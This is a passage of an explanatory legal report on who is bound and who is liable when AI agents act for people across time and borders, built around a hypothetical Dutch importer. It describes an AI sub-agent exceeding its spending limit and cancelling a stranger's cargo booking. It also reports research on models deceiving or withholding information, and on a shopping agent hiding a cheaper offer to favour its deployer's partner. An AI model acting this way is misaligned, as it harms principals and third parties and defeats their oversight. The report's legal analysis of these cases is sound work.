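# Legal authority and accountability when AI agents act for people over time and across borders

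## What it means to delegate to an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. People and companies use AI agents to order goods, book travel, make payments, negotiate terms and pass parts of a job on to other AI agents. These actions can have legal effects. An order may create a contract, and a mistake may injure somebody outside the arrangement. The law attaches such effects to legal persons, which are human beings and organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that no AI system has yet received this status. So when an AI agent's action has legal effects, somebody has to work out which legal person or persons they fall on.

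### An importer, its agent and two losses

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch importer authorises an AI agent to buy components for 24 months. The agent may spend up to €20,000 on any one order and €200,000 in any quarter, which allows at most €1.6 million over the term. An Irish company with €100,000 in assets sells the agent, which runs on a model built by a US company.

In month 14 the agent takes on a Singapore firm's AI agent as a sub-agent. The sub-agent commits the importer to a €65,000 order from a Vietnamese supplier, more than three times the limit. But the importer had paid the same supplier for two earlier orders above the limit without protesting. To speed delivery of the new order, the sub-agent cancels a stranger's cargo booking in Singapore, and the stranger loses €400,000.

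There are two losses. The first is the price of an order the importer does not want. The importer will bear this loss if the order is binding, and the supplier may bear it if the order is not. The second loss falls on someone who never dealt with the importer, the supplier or either AI agent.

The importer is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. It is also the *user*, because it set the agent its task. The US company is the *developer*, which builds the model. A *deployer* is the business that offers or operates an agent, so the Irish company is the deployer of the purchasing agent and the Singapore firm is the deployer of the sub-agent. The supplier and the stranger are both *third parties*, meaning anyone outside the delegation who deals with the agent or is affected by what it does. These labels are not fully settled, and commercial documents often use "deploying"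 for the business customer, here the importer.

The word "agent" causes more confusion. In law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the definition in the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, under which one person shows assent to another acting on their behalf and the other consents to do so. Because this definition requires two consenting persons, it excludes software. Kolt still finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong with AI agents, since they raise the same problems of discretion, loyalty and hidden information. But calling software an "agent" does not determine whether it can legally bind anyone.

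### Five questions about one act

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must report back or ask before certain steps, whether it may hand work to other agents, human or artificial, or who is liable if somebody is harmed. The importer's instruction is far more careful, with two spending limits and an end date, but its terms still do not cover sub-agents or other people's cargo.

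It helps to keep five questions apart.

*Capability* is what the agent can do. It depends on the model and on the accounts, tools and passwords within the agent's reach. (Legal "capacity" is a different matter. A child may be perfectly capable of pressing a "buy" button and still lack the legal capacity to make the contract.)

*Authority* is what the agent is permitted to do. It comes from a principal who holds the right in question or received it from someone else. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu stress how easily authority is confused with technical ability in automated systems. A human employee generally understands that being able to open the safe is not permission to open it. Software needs explicit controls to enforce that distinction, and without them it will act to the limit of its access.

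*Attribution* is the legal rule that treats an act as a particular person's act. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty for harm or wrongdoing. *Accountability* is wider. An accountable person can be identified, must explain the act, and faces consequences for it.

| Question | The €65,000 order | The cancelled booking |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the agent do? | It could place an order above €20,000, since nothing stopped it | The sub-agent could cancel a booking that had nothing to do with the importer |
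| Authority: what may it do? | The stated limit forbids the order, though the two earlier payments complicate the answer | Nobody with a right over the booking gave permission |
| Attribution: whose act is it? | Perhaps the importer's, if the supplier could reasonably rely on those payments | Open: the importer, the Irish company and the Singapore firm are all candidates |
| Liability: who must pay? | The importer owes the price if the order binds it, and may then try to recover from the Irish company | Whoever a court holds responsible, if that person has the money |
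| Accountability: who must explain? | The importer can explain the limit, but the Irish company is likelier to hold records of why the agent exceeded it | The Singapore firm is likeliest to hold the records, and the stranger may not know that the firm exists |

The answers differ within a single column. An order that the importer did not authorise its agent to place can still bind the importer to the supplier. The firm best placed to explain the cancellation may owe no compensation for it. If a court holds the Irish company liable for the stranger's whole loss, the company's assets will cover at most a quarter of it. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof* because it has too few reachable assets to pay what the court awards.

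The AI developer Anthropic distinguishes attribution from liability in the registration statement for its stock market debut, which Blycha and colleagues quote. On attribution, it treats as unclear when an AI agent's acts would create binding obligations for the user or the business deploying it. On liability, it warns investors that it may face claims for harm its agents cause "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Such claims could arise however the attribution question is resolved. Companies use a prospectus to list every risk their lawyers can think of, so the passage is weak evidence that such claims would succeed, but better evidence that these legal questions are unsettled.

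### Before the act and after the harm

Some rules operate before an act, such as a payment system's rejection of any order above €20,000, or a supplier's refusal to deal with an AI agent until it presents a credential (a digitally signed statement of its authority that others can check). Other rules operate after harm has occurred, when a court decides whether the contract is binding, calculates the loss and orders somebody to pay.

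How much this difference matters depends on whether the act can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features that should determine how much freedom an agent has in a delegated task. It calls for tighter limits on an agent that executes a trade or deletes a database than on one that drafts an email. The importer's two losses differ in the same way. The supplier might agree to cancel the order or find another buyer for the parts. Once the stranger's ship has sailed, no court can restore the place on it, and the only remedy left is a claim for money against someone able to pay.

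Rules of the second kind also work in advance, because people who expect to pay for harm take care to avoid it. Blycha and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI agents. A person remembers a penalty and behaves differently afterwards, but an AI agent has no assets or liberty to lose. The penalty falls instead on somebody who was absent when the agent acted and who cannot supervise each act at machine speed. The argument is sound for the agent itself, but it seems to understate what the person can do. An importer that has to pay for one €65,000 order can lower the limits, change the supplier's instructions or cancel the agent's access the next morning. Liability can therefore still improve conduct if it reaches somebody who controls the agent and has something to lose. Blycha and colleagues also designed a proposed system for checking authority before each act, which is a reason to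 read their account of the gap with some caution.

Setting a rule in advance does not enforce it, either. Bucci and Lu separate three steps: stating a policy, evaluating whether a particular action satisfies it, and preventing the action if it does not. The importer stated a policy. Whether or not its payments were evaluated against that policy, the third step failed, and the importer paid two invoices that a working limit would have stopped.

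### What time and borders add

A person who asks an AI agent to book a flight this afternoon knows roughly the conditions under which it will act, but a 24-month grant of authority has to cover conditions nobody has seen yet. The importer may need fewer components. The developer may replace the model, so the system placing orders in month 14 is no longer the one the importer tried in month 1. The manager who used to read every order may have left or stopped reading them after a year without incident.

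An agent's authority can change while the wording of the grant stays the same. Bucci and Lu point out that a delegation valid when granted may no longer be valid when the agent uses it, because the principal has withdrawn it, a condition has changed, or the agent's own earlier acts have used it up. Ten orders of €20,000, for example, use up the importer's quarterly limit, and any further order that quarter falls outside the grant, however small it is. The two unprotested payments, by contrast, may have given the supplier reason to believe that the agent had wider authority than the importer ever put in writing.

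When a case crosses borders, the five questions can arise in more than one country. This case touches the Netherlands, Ireland, the United States, Singapore and Vietnam. Courts in several of these countries may be willing to hear a claim, and they may apply different laws and reach different conclusions. The stranger may also win in Singapore and then find that the defendant's money is in Ireland, where the stranger can collect only what an Irish court will enforce. There are few shared rules to rely on. In a July 2026 statement cited by Blycha and colleagues, the Emerging Payments Association Asia reported that the Asia-Pacific region had no agreed standard for who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its mandate.

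### How long and how independently AI agents work

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

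A horizon of a week does not mean that the agent ran for a week, and it does not directly measure how long people leave agents in charge. The importer's agent has a great many short tasks under a 24-month grant, not one 24-month task, and the risk grows with the number of orders that nobody checks. Evidence on how closely people supervise agents is thinner and comes mostly from programming. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes Anthropic's agents as able to run on their own for days at a time with deep access to customers' systems. Inside the company, the average number of human interventions in a session with its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's account, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*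 (2026), adds that models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. A later Anthropic study, covering about 235,000 people up to April 2026, put average use of the same tool at 20 hours a week.

Agents have not become equally reliable at every kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models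 on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Buying components is different work, and probably easier most of the time, but deciding whether a delivery is urgent enough to justify an unusual step is closer to the kind of judgment that models still make badly.

In response, banks have begun to block external AI agents from customer accounts. Blycha and colleagues quote Jeff McMillan, formerly head of firmwide AI at Morgan Stanley, as explaining that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised it to do, or deciding who is liable when it goes wrong.

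### Technical permission and legal authority

McMillan's complaint is largely about *legibility*, the degree to which others can tell who authorised an agent, to do what, and until when. Blycha and colleagues, who use the term somewhat more broadly, argue that current technical systems do not provide it. Those systems can establish that an AI agent exists and has permission to connect, but not which person answers for the agent, under what legal authority it acts, or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

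In the worked example, one AI agent makes payments for a bank and another manages cash for the bank's corporate customer. The two exchange a payment instruction using digital keys and access tokens, which determine what each may do inside the other's systems. During the transaction, neither agent can consult the customer's delegation to its agent, the bank's own limits of authority or the credit agreement between the companies, which are on paper or in separate databases. Software does check any thresholds that someone has configured. If a threshold differs from the underlying document, the software processes the payment according to the threshold.

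Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that many engineers see no gap here, because they think existing protocols already answer these questions and the law will go on applying as it does now. These engineers are right about the law. A court can decide whether the €65,000 order binds the importer without any new technology. But the supplier had to decide whether to accept the order on the day it arrived. It could see a working account and two paid invoices for similar amounts, but it had never read the grant that contained the €20,000 limit.

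## Authority to act in someone's name

Suppliers faced the Vietnamese firm's problem long before software placed orders. When someone says they are buying for a company, the supplier has to decide whether the company will pay. Courts in countries whose legal systems descend from English law, including Ireland, Singapore and the United States, answer such questions with *agency law*. American lawyers usually begin with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a statement of the rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not legislation, and the rules vary between US states, but many courts follow it.

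Section 1.01 of the Restatement describes a relationship between two persons. If the importer had hired a human buyer instead of software, the importer would have to *assent* to the buyer acting for it, and show that assent in words or conduct. The buyer would have to act *on the importer's behalf*, which rules out a trader who buys parts to resell them to the importer at a profit. The importer would need *control*, meaning that it could give further instructions and end the arrangement, though it need not watch every purchase. The buyer would also have to *consent*, so the importer could not make somebody its agent just by announcing it.

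The relationship is also *fiduciary*, so the buyer has to put the importer's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference.

### When an agent's act binds the principal

An agent with *actual authority* binds the principal. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wants the act, based on what the principal has said or done. *Express authority* comes from the principal's words, such as "buy these components, up to €20,000 an order". *Implied authority* covers acts that the principal didn't mention but that are part of the task. To adapt an example from Open Casebook, a mechanic asked to repair a brake has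 implied authority to use a wrench, but not to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

An agent's implied authority often depends on the principal's instructions and the circumstances. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a manager who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The manager says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150, because the deadline was tight and the manager said nothing about price. In a variant from Riedl and Desai, the principal caps the cost at $100, and an agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50.

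*Apparent authority* depends instead on what the third party reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains. It can bind a principal who privately forbade the act. If a company gives someone the title "VP of Operations" and a matching business card, a seller may be able to hold the company to a large contract that it never allowed that person to sign. But the seller's belief has to trace back to something the principal said or did, so people can't bind a company just by claiming to represent it. Under *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the supposed agent's acts are never enough by themselves.

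Under the Restatement, a principal's silence amounts to a statement when a reasonable person would have spoken up to correct the impression that others were forming. A Texas court quoted this rule in a case reproduced in Hall Approved's *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*. Texas courts also require that the third party's belief in the agent's authority be one that a prudent person would hold after diligently trying to find out what the agent may do.

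Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that a principal should be liable for an act it prohibited because people who choose to act through agents should not escape the consequences of that choice. Desai and Riedl add that suppliers would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the contracts that turned out well and disown the others.

A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called *ratification*. Paying the bill or keeping the goods may count as ratification, even without a formal statement. But the principal must know what it is accepting. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a telephone-marketing case in which the court found that none of five companies had ratified the marketing firm's acts. The firm was not the agent of four of them and had not claimed to be. It had an agency relationship with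 the fifth, but that company did not know of the unlawful conduct and had no information that should have led it to investigate.

When none of these rules binds the principal, the third party can make a claim against the agent. A person who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so (the *warranty of authority*), and owes compensation if they do not. An agent who conceals the principal's identity or existence may also have to perform the contract, because the third party had nobody else whose credit it could check. An agent who names the principal and stays within their authority is not a party to the contract.

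### The Dutch rule on appearances

The importer is Dutch, and the Netherlands has a civil-law system, which starts from a code rather than court decisions, but much of the result is the same. MAAK's *Power of Attorney for Concluding Dutch Contracts* explains that a principal can grant authority expressly or by implication under the Dutch Civil Code. Ratification has the same effect as a grant made beforehand, according to TELFA, an alliance of European law firms.

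Dutch law gives a supplier a broader basis than the common law for proving an appearance of authority. According to Stibbe's *Unauthorized representation*, the supplier must actually and reasonably have assumed that the agent had enough authority. That assumption may rest on the principal's statements or conduct, as at common law, or on circumstances that are at the principal's own risk and that people would generally take as a sign of authority. A purchasing system that the importer chose, connected to its bank account and left running seems a plausible example of such a risk. If so, the supplier's case would be somewhat easier to make under Dutch law, although Dutch courts look at all the circumstances.

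### Whether software can be an agent in law

Anyone arguing that the importer's AI agent is legally its agent would have to show the importer's assent, action on the importer's behalf, control by the importer and the AI agent's consent. They would also have to show that the AI agent is a person, a requirement implicit in section 1.01.

Assent is the easiest element to find, since the importer configured the system and set its limits. The AI agent also acts on the importer's behalf in the ordinary sense, because it orders parts for the importer's business and in the importer's name.

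The importer's control over the system is less clear. The importer can lower the limits or cut off access, but other companies' instructions also steer the system. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper written for a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it and the one that built a product around it. When their instructions conflict with the user's, the system often follows theirs. Human agents also have employers and professional rules to follow, so shared control alone would probably not defeat the argument.

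Software can't consent to act for someone the way a human can. A program can output the words "I agree", but a person who agrees to buy on someone's behalf takes on duties that they could have refused and can be held responsible for breaking. Desai and Riedl observe that people build and launch software without any agreement between the software and its user.

The argument also fails on personhood. Section 1.04 limits principals and agents to individuals, organisations with legal capacity, governmental bodies and any other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e to that section rules out a computer program as either principal or agent and adds that, at present, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger's textbook (2011) takes the same position, even for a program that serves as an intermediary.

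Kolt finds two weaknesses in the comment. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and the comment cites only one article in support while omitting earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that a computer used in the same way as a human agent should receive the same legal treatment. These criticisms are fair, but they do little to change the position of the importer's AI agent, which lacks legal capacity. A model does not acquire that capacity by becoming better at buying components, but a legislature could grant it. An AI system with legal capacity would fit the last category in section 1.04 as it stands, though someone would still have to explain what its consent consisted of.

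It is also unclear that anyone dealing with the importer would gain. One proposal, which Kolt traces to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows with the system's autonomy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just where autonomy causes the most trouble, because a principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The importer could disown a surprising order by saying that its agent went too far. That defence is harder to make if the software is only the importer's instrument, since the order is then the importer's own act, perhaps one made by mistake. (Many countries have statutes on automated contracts that can settle the point without agency law.)

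A company that operates an AI agent can itself be an agent in law, because a company is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company supplying AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency called LitAI whose software pitches novels to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent in law, and the paper argues that it must take full responsibility for what the software does. By contrast, a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent for a flight under $300 is at best a third party, because the software serves the airline.

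The Irish company may therefore be the importer's agent if it agreed to buy components for the importer, but not if it only supplied software. Its terms of service probably state that it only supplies software.

### Agency law as a guide to what goes wrong

Scholars can still learn from agency law without claiming that it governs software. Kolt combines agency law with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when the person doing a job has different goals from the person who wants it done. He identifies problems of information, discretionary authority, loyalty and delegation. His example of an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million raises all four.

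At first, the user has little idea how good a general-purpose assistant is at retail. Afterwards, the user can easily see the profit in the account, but not whether the agent earned it honestly. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal material facts, including the agent's own breaches. Kolt thinks it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows", and models can withhold information and deceive.

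The instruction also leaves nearly everything to the agent's discretion, including what to sell, whom to sell it to and how to advertise. A human agent must interpret a vague instruction as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask what the principal meant. Kolt describes an approach that trains AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But answering their questions takes up some of the time that users meant to save by delegating.

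Under the duty of loyalty, a human agent may not take a secret profit, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's information. Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. A more ordinary reason they may fail their users is that profit-seeking companies build them. A retail agent might, for instance, pass the user's confidential data to a company that wants to train new models.

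Finally, the retail agent may hand part of the job to another AI agent or hire a person. A human agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well. The same question arises in the importer's case, where the Singapore subagent cancelled a stranger's cargo booking.

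Kolt doubts that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work for software, so the analogy is more useful for finding problems than for solving them.

### Loyalty and the missing third party

Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a professor of business law, argue that developers have made progress on discretion but have neglected loyalty and third parties. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which makes the models better at interpreting incomplete instructions. A shopping agent can meet all three standards and still be disloyal. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys at $450 because the company that deploys it has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer.

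A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The deployer of an AI agent can arrange it through the system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Riedl and Desai note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above the user's.

Computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its objective, leaving out third parties. A restaurant that takes a booking from a bot cannot tell whether the bot acts for a regular customer or for someone who plans to resell the table and may leave it empty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they act for. Otherwise, they rely heavily on existing commercial systems, which check that a buyer can pay and let a bank reverse many mistaken purchases. These safeguards are more reassuring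 for the dozen eggs that one AI agent bought for $31 than for the importer's purchase. Proof that the importer has €65,000 does not show that it agreed to spend it, and a supplier that has already made the parts will not want the payment reversed.

In their longer article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) illustrates this approach with a set of tests for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf. It turns five duties of a human agent (loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence) into events that a program can check for in a log. These checks work whether or not software can consent to anything. An AI agent breaches loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the person's current limit, and obedience if it takes a binding step outside its authority. The agent earns no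 credit merely for reaching a deal, and when no acceptable deal exists, the correct result is no deal.

The analogy between AI agents and legal agents can harm customers. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that people who buy an "agent" will assume it is their agent in law, with a duty of loyalty and responsibility for its mistakes. Advertising and a conversational manner encourage this assumption. But several companies shape what the system does, and the provider's terms of service may limit what a disappointed user can recover. The paper also argues that a completely loyal system would be dangerous because it would carry out a user's illegal or harmful orders. This seems to be more an objection to unlimited obedience than to loyalty, because a human agent's duty to the principal has never included breaking the law. The warning about customers is still sound, and a provider could act on it by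 stating plainly whose instructions come first.

### The €65,000 order

Suppose a court treats the importer's AI agent like a human buyer. The agent has no express authority for the order, which exceeds the limit by €45,000. Implied authority is hard to argue, although a human buyer who had twice exceeded the limit and seen the importer pay both times might reasonably conclude that the limit no longer mattered. The Business Professor's *Agent Authority to Contract for Business*, a teaching page, states the general rule that accepting unauthorised acts widens an agent's authority for later ones. But actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear what reasonable belief means for a program.

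Apparent authority gives the supplier a better argument because it depends on the supplier's belief and does not require the software to believe anything. Nothing indicated to the supplier that the two earlier payments were exceptions to a limit.

Much then depends on who made the payments. If a manager approved them, the supplier can point to the importer's own conduct. If the AI agent both placed the orders and paid for them, the importer can argue that the supplier relied only on the acts of the supposed agent. The supplier would answer that the importer gave the agent access to the account and did not object as the payments went out. The supplier's argument is probably stronger, especially under the Dutch rule about circumstances at the principal's own risk.

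The sub-agent is a harder problem for the supplier. Two paid invoices were evidence that the importer's purchasing agent could place large orders, but not that a system run by a firm in Singapore could. If the new order came through the same account and in the same form as the earlier ones, the supplier had little reason to notice a change. If it came from an unfamiliar sender, a prudent supplier would have emailed the importer to check. The importer could have prevented the dispute just as easily by telling the supplier, after the first large invoice, that its purchasing agent had no authority above €20,000.

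Even if the supplier cannot establish apparent authority, the importer may later bind itself by ratifying the order. A manager who has read the order might write to ask for a different delivery date, or the factory might start using the components. Either act treats the order as the importer's own and could ratify it. The importer has a better defence if its software accepted the delivery and paid the invoice before any employee knew of the order. That defence weakens once the payment appears in the accounts, because a third invoice above the limit should make a company investigate. An importer that wants to reject the order should tell the supplier promptly and not use the components.

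If the importer escapes liability, the supplier would normally claim against the agent for breach of warranty of authority. A human agent would owe compensation, but the AI agent has no money and, in law, has promised nothing. The Irish company could pay €65,000 from its €100,000 in assets, unless the stranger with the €400,000 loss had collected first. To recover from the Irish company, or from the Singapore firm whose system placed the order, the supplier would have to show that the company had itself claimed to act for the importer. Both companies may have been unaware of the order.

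## Whose act it is when an AI agent acts

The supplier may be able to enforce the €65,000 order without relying on agency law. Courts and legislatures usually treat software as a tool, so whatever it does counts as the act of the person using it. On this view, the AI agent needs no authority to buy, just as a web form would need none if one of the importer's employees had typed the order into it.

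### Software as its user's tool

Air Canada tried to avoid this rule in the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

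US statutes on electronic transactions reach a similar position for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 states have enacted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions. The official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, despite the name. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, and they added that courts might read the definition differently if later programs learned to change their own instructions.

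The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The hardest question is still whether that person is the importer, the Irish company or the Singapore firm, because the tool rule establishes only that the software is not the responsible party.

### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

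In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can copy into their own statutes. It published the Model Law with an article-by-article guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without needing a human to review each action, whether or not its output is predictable, so it covers AI agents. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest that software has a will of its own. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

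Article 7 governs attribution. Under its first paragraph, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing actions. For example, a buyer and a supplier might agree that any order signed with the buyer's digital key counts as the buyer's order. The rules of a trading platform can set such a procedure for everyone who trades there.

If the parties have not agreed how to attribute an action, the second paragraph attributes it to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties had dealt with each other before. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step. The user also need not be the company that runs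 the system, since businesses now buy and sell through systems that others design and operate. If the user is acting for someone else, agency law still governs that relationship.

The third paragraph prevents a person from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The fourth separates attribution from its legal consequences. A company whose system placed an absurd order therefore can't deny that the order was its own, but it may still be able to cancel the contract under the ordinary law of mistake.

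Article 7 can be harsher on a principal than agency law. A human buyer who exceeds a private spending limit does not bind the company without some further ground, such as apparent authority. Article 7 has no such condition. It attributes an AI agent's action to the user even if the user had forbidden it and had done nothing to suggest it was authorized.

Article 8 gives some of this protection back. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. But the other party may not rely on the action if two conditions are both met:

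- the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a factory's system has ordered 500 valves a month for years and suddenly orders 500,000. A supplier that filled all the earlier orders and ships the 500,000 without querying the change probably could not enforce the contract. A new supplier that receives an order for 5,000 valves when the factory wanted 500 has no reason to suspect anything, so the factory would need another defence. Article 8 covers both malfunctions and surprising results from a system working as designed.

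The drafters made Article 8 optional. Some thought the existing rules on mistake were enough and worried that a special rule for machines would interfere with those rules. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law whether people deal on paper, online or through software.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that all states consider doing so. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expected national legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities. Wide adoption is possible but can be slow. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce had reached more than 90 states by 2024, nearly three decades later.

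### Writing the rule into a contract

Businesses that do not want to wait can put similar rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting such terms with UNCITRAL at the European Law Institute, which proposes improvements to European law. Their text of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

The draft begins with the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its own automated system does. It then offers four ways to deal with unexpected outcomes.

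| Option | When the user escapes the action | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The action is an "unexpected outcome" as the contract defines it | Nothing further |
| B | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party agrees to set it aside | Object promptly, so that both parties can review the action |
| C | The action is an "unexpected outcome" as the contract defines it | Give prompt notice rejecting the action, or prompt notice accepting it |
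| D | The action is an "unexpected outcome" as the contract defines it | Give prompt notice rejecting the action, or be bound by it |

How the parties define an unexpected outcome matters as much as which option they choose. They can define it as an action outside the contract's limits, an action they could not reasonably have expected, or an action that deviates from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. Under the last definition, a supplier could lose a sale because of a spending limit it had never seen, so a careful supplier would insist on putting the limit in the contract.

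Option D suits a relationship like the importer's. If the importer and the supplier had agreed to it and written the €20,000 limit into their contract, the importer's silence would have bound it to the first two oversized orders. It could still have rejected the third by objecting promptly. Option C leaves a gap here, because it requires notice either way but doesn't state what happens if the importer says nothing.

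The parties can also list the systems that may place orders. Under one version of the term, a party that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of that system's actions and must compensate the other side for any resulting loss. If the parties also agree to this, it cannot use the excuse that the outcome was unexpected. Such a term would have settled the question of the Singapore sub-agent in advance. But these terms bind only the parties to the contract, so they would not help the stranger whose cargo booking disappeared.

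### Whose knowledge counts

Article 8 and the law of mistake in many countries depend partly on what the other party knew. That test is hard to apply when the other party also used software. Singapore's highest court dealt with this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute about trades that no human had reviewed.

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its own trading program off from outside prices, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it detected too few orders. The software sold ether at that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

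Because B2C2's software could not know anything, the majority looked at what its programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the default price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, not to exploit mistaken buyers, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once.

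The majority's reasoning depended on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. That reasoning is hard to extend to an AI agent built on a general-purpose model. The US developer's staff trained the importer's model without knowing that the supplier existed, and nobody wrote code that chose €65,000. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person started using it, but they left the matter to judges. Lord Mance's test seems easier to apply to AI agents, since it does not require a programmer who foresaw the transaction. But it gives firms that trade at machine speed less certainty, because a court may later decide that a human would have noticed something wrong.

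### The €65,000 order under Articles 7 and 8

If the country whose law governs the order has enacted both articles, the order is the act of whoever used the system to place it, because the importer and the supplier did not agree on a procedure.

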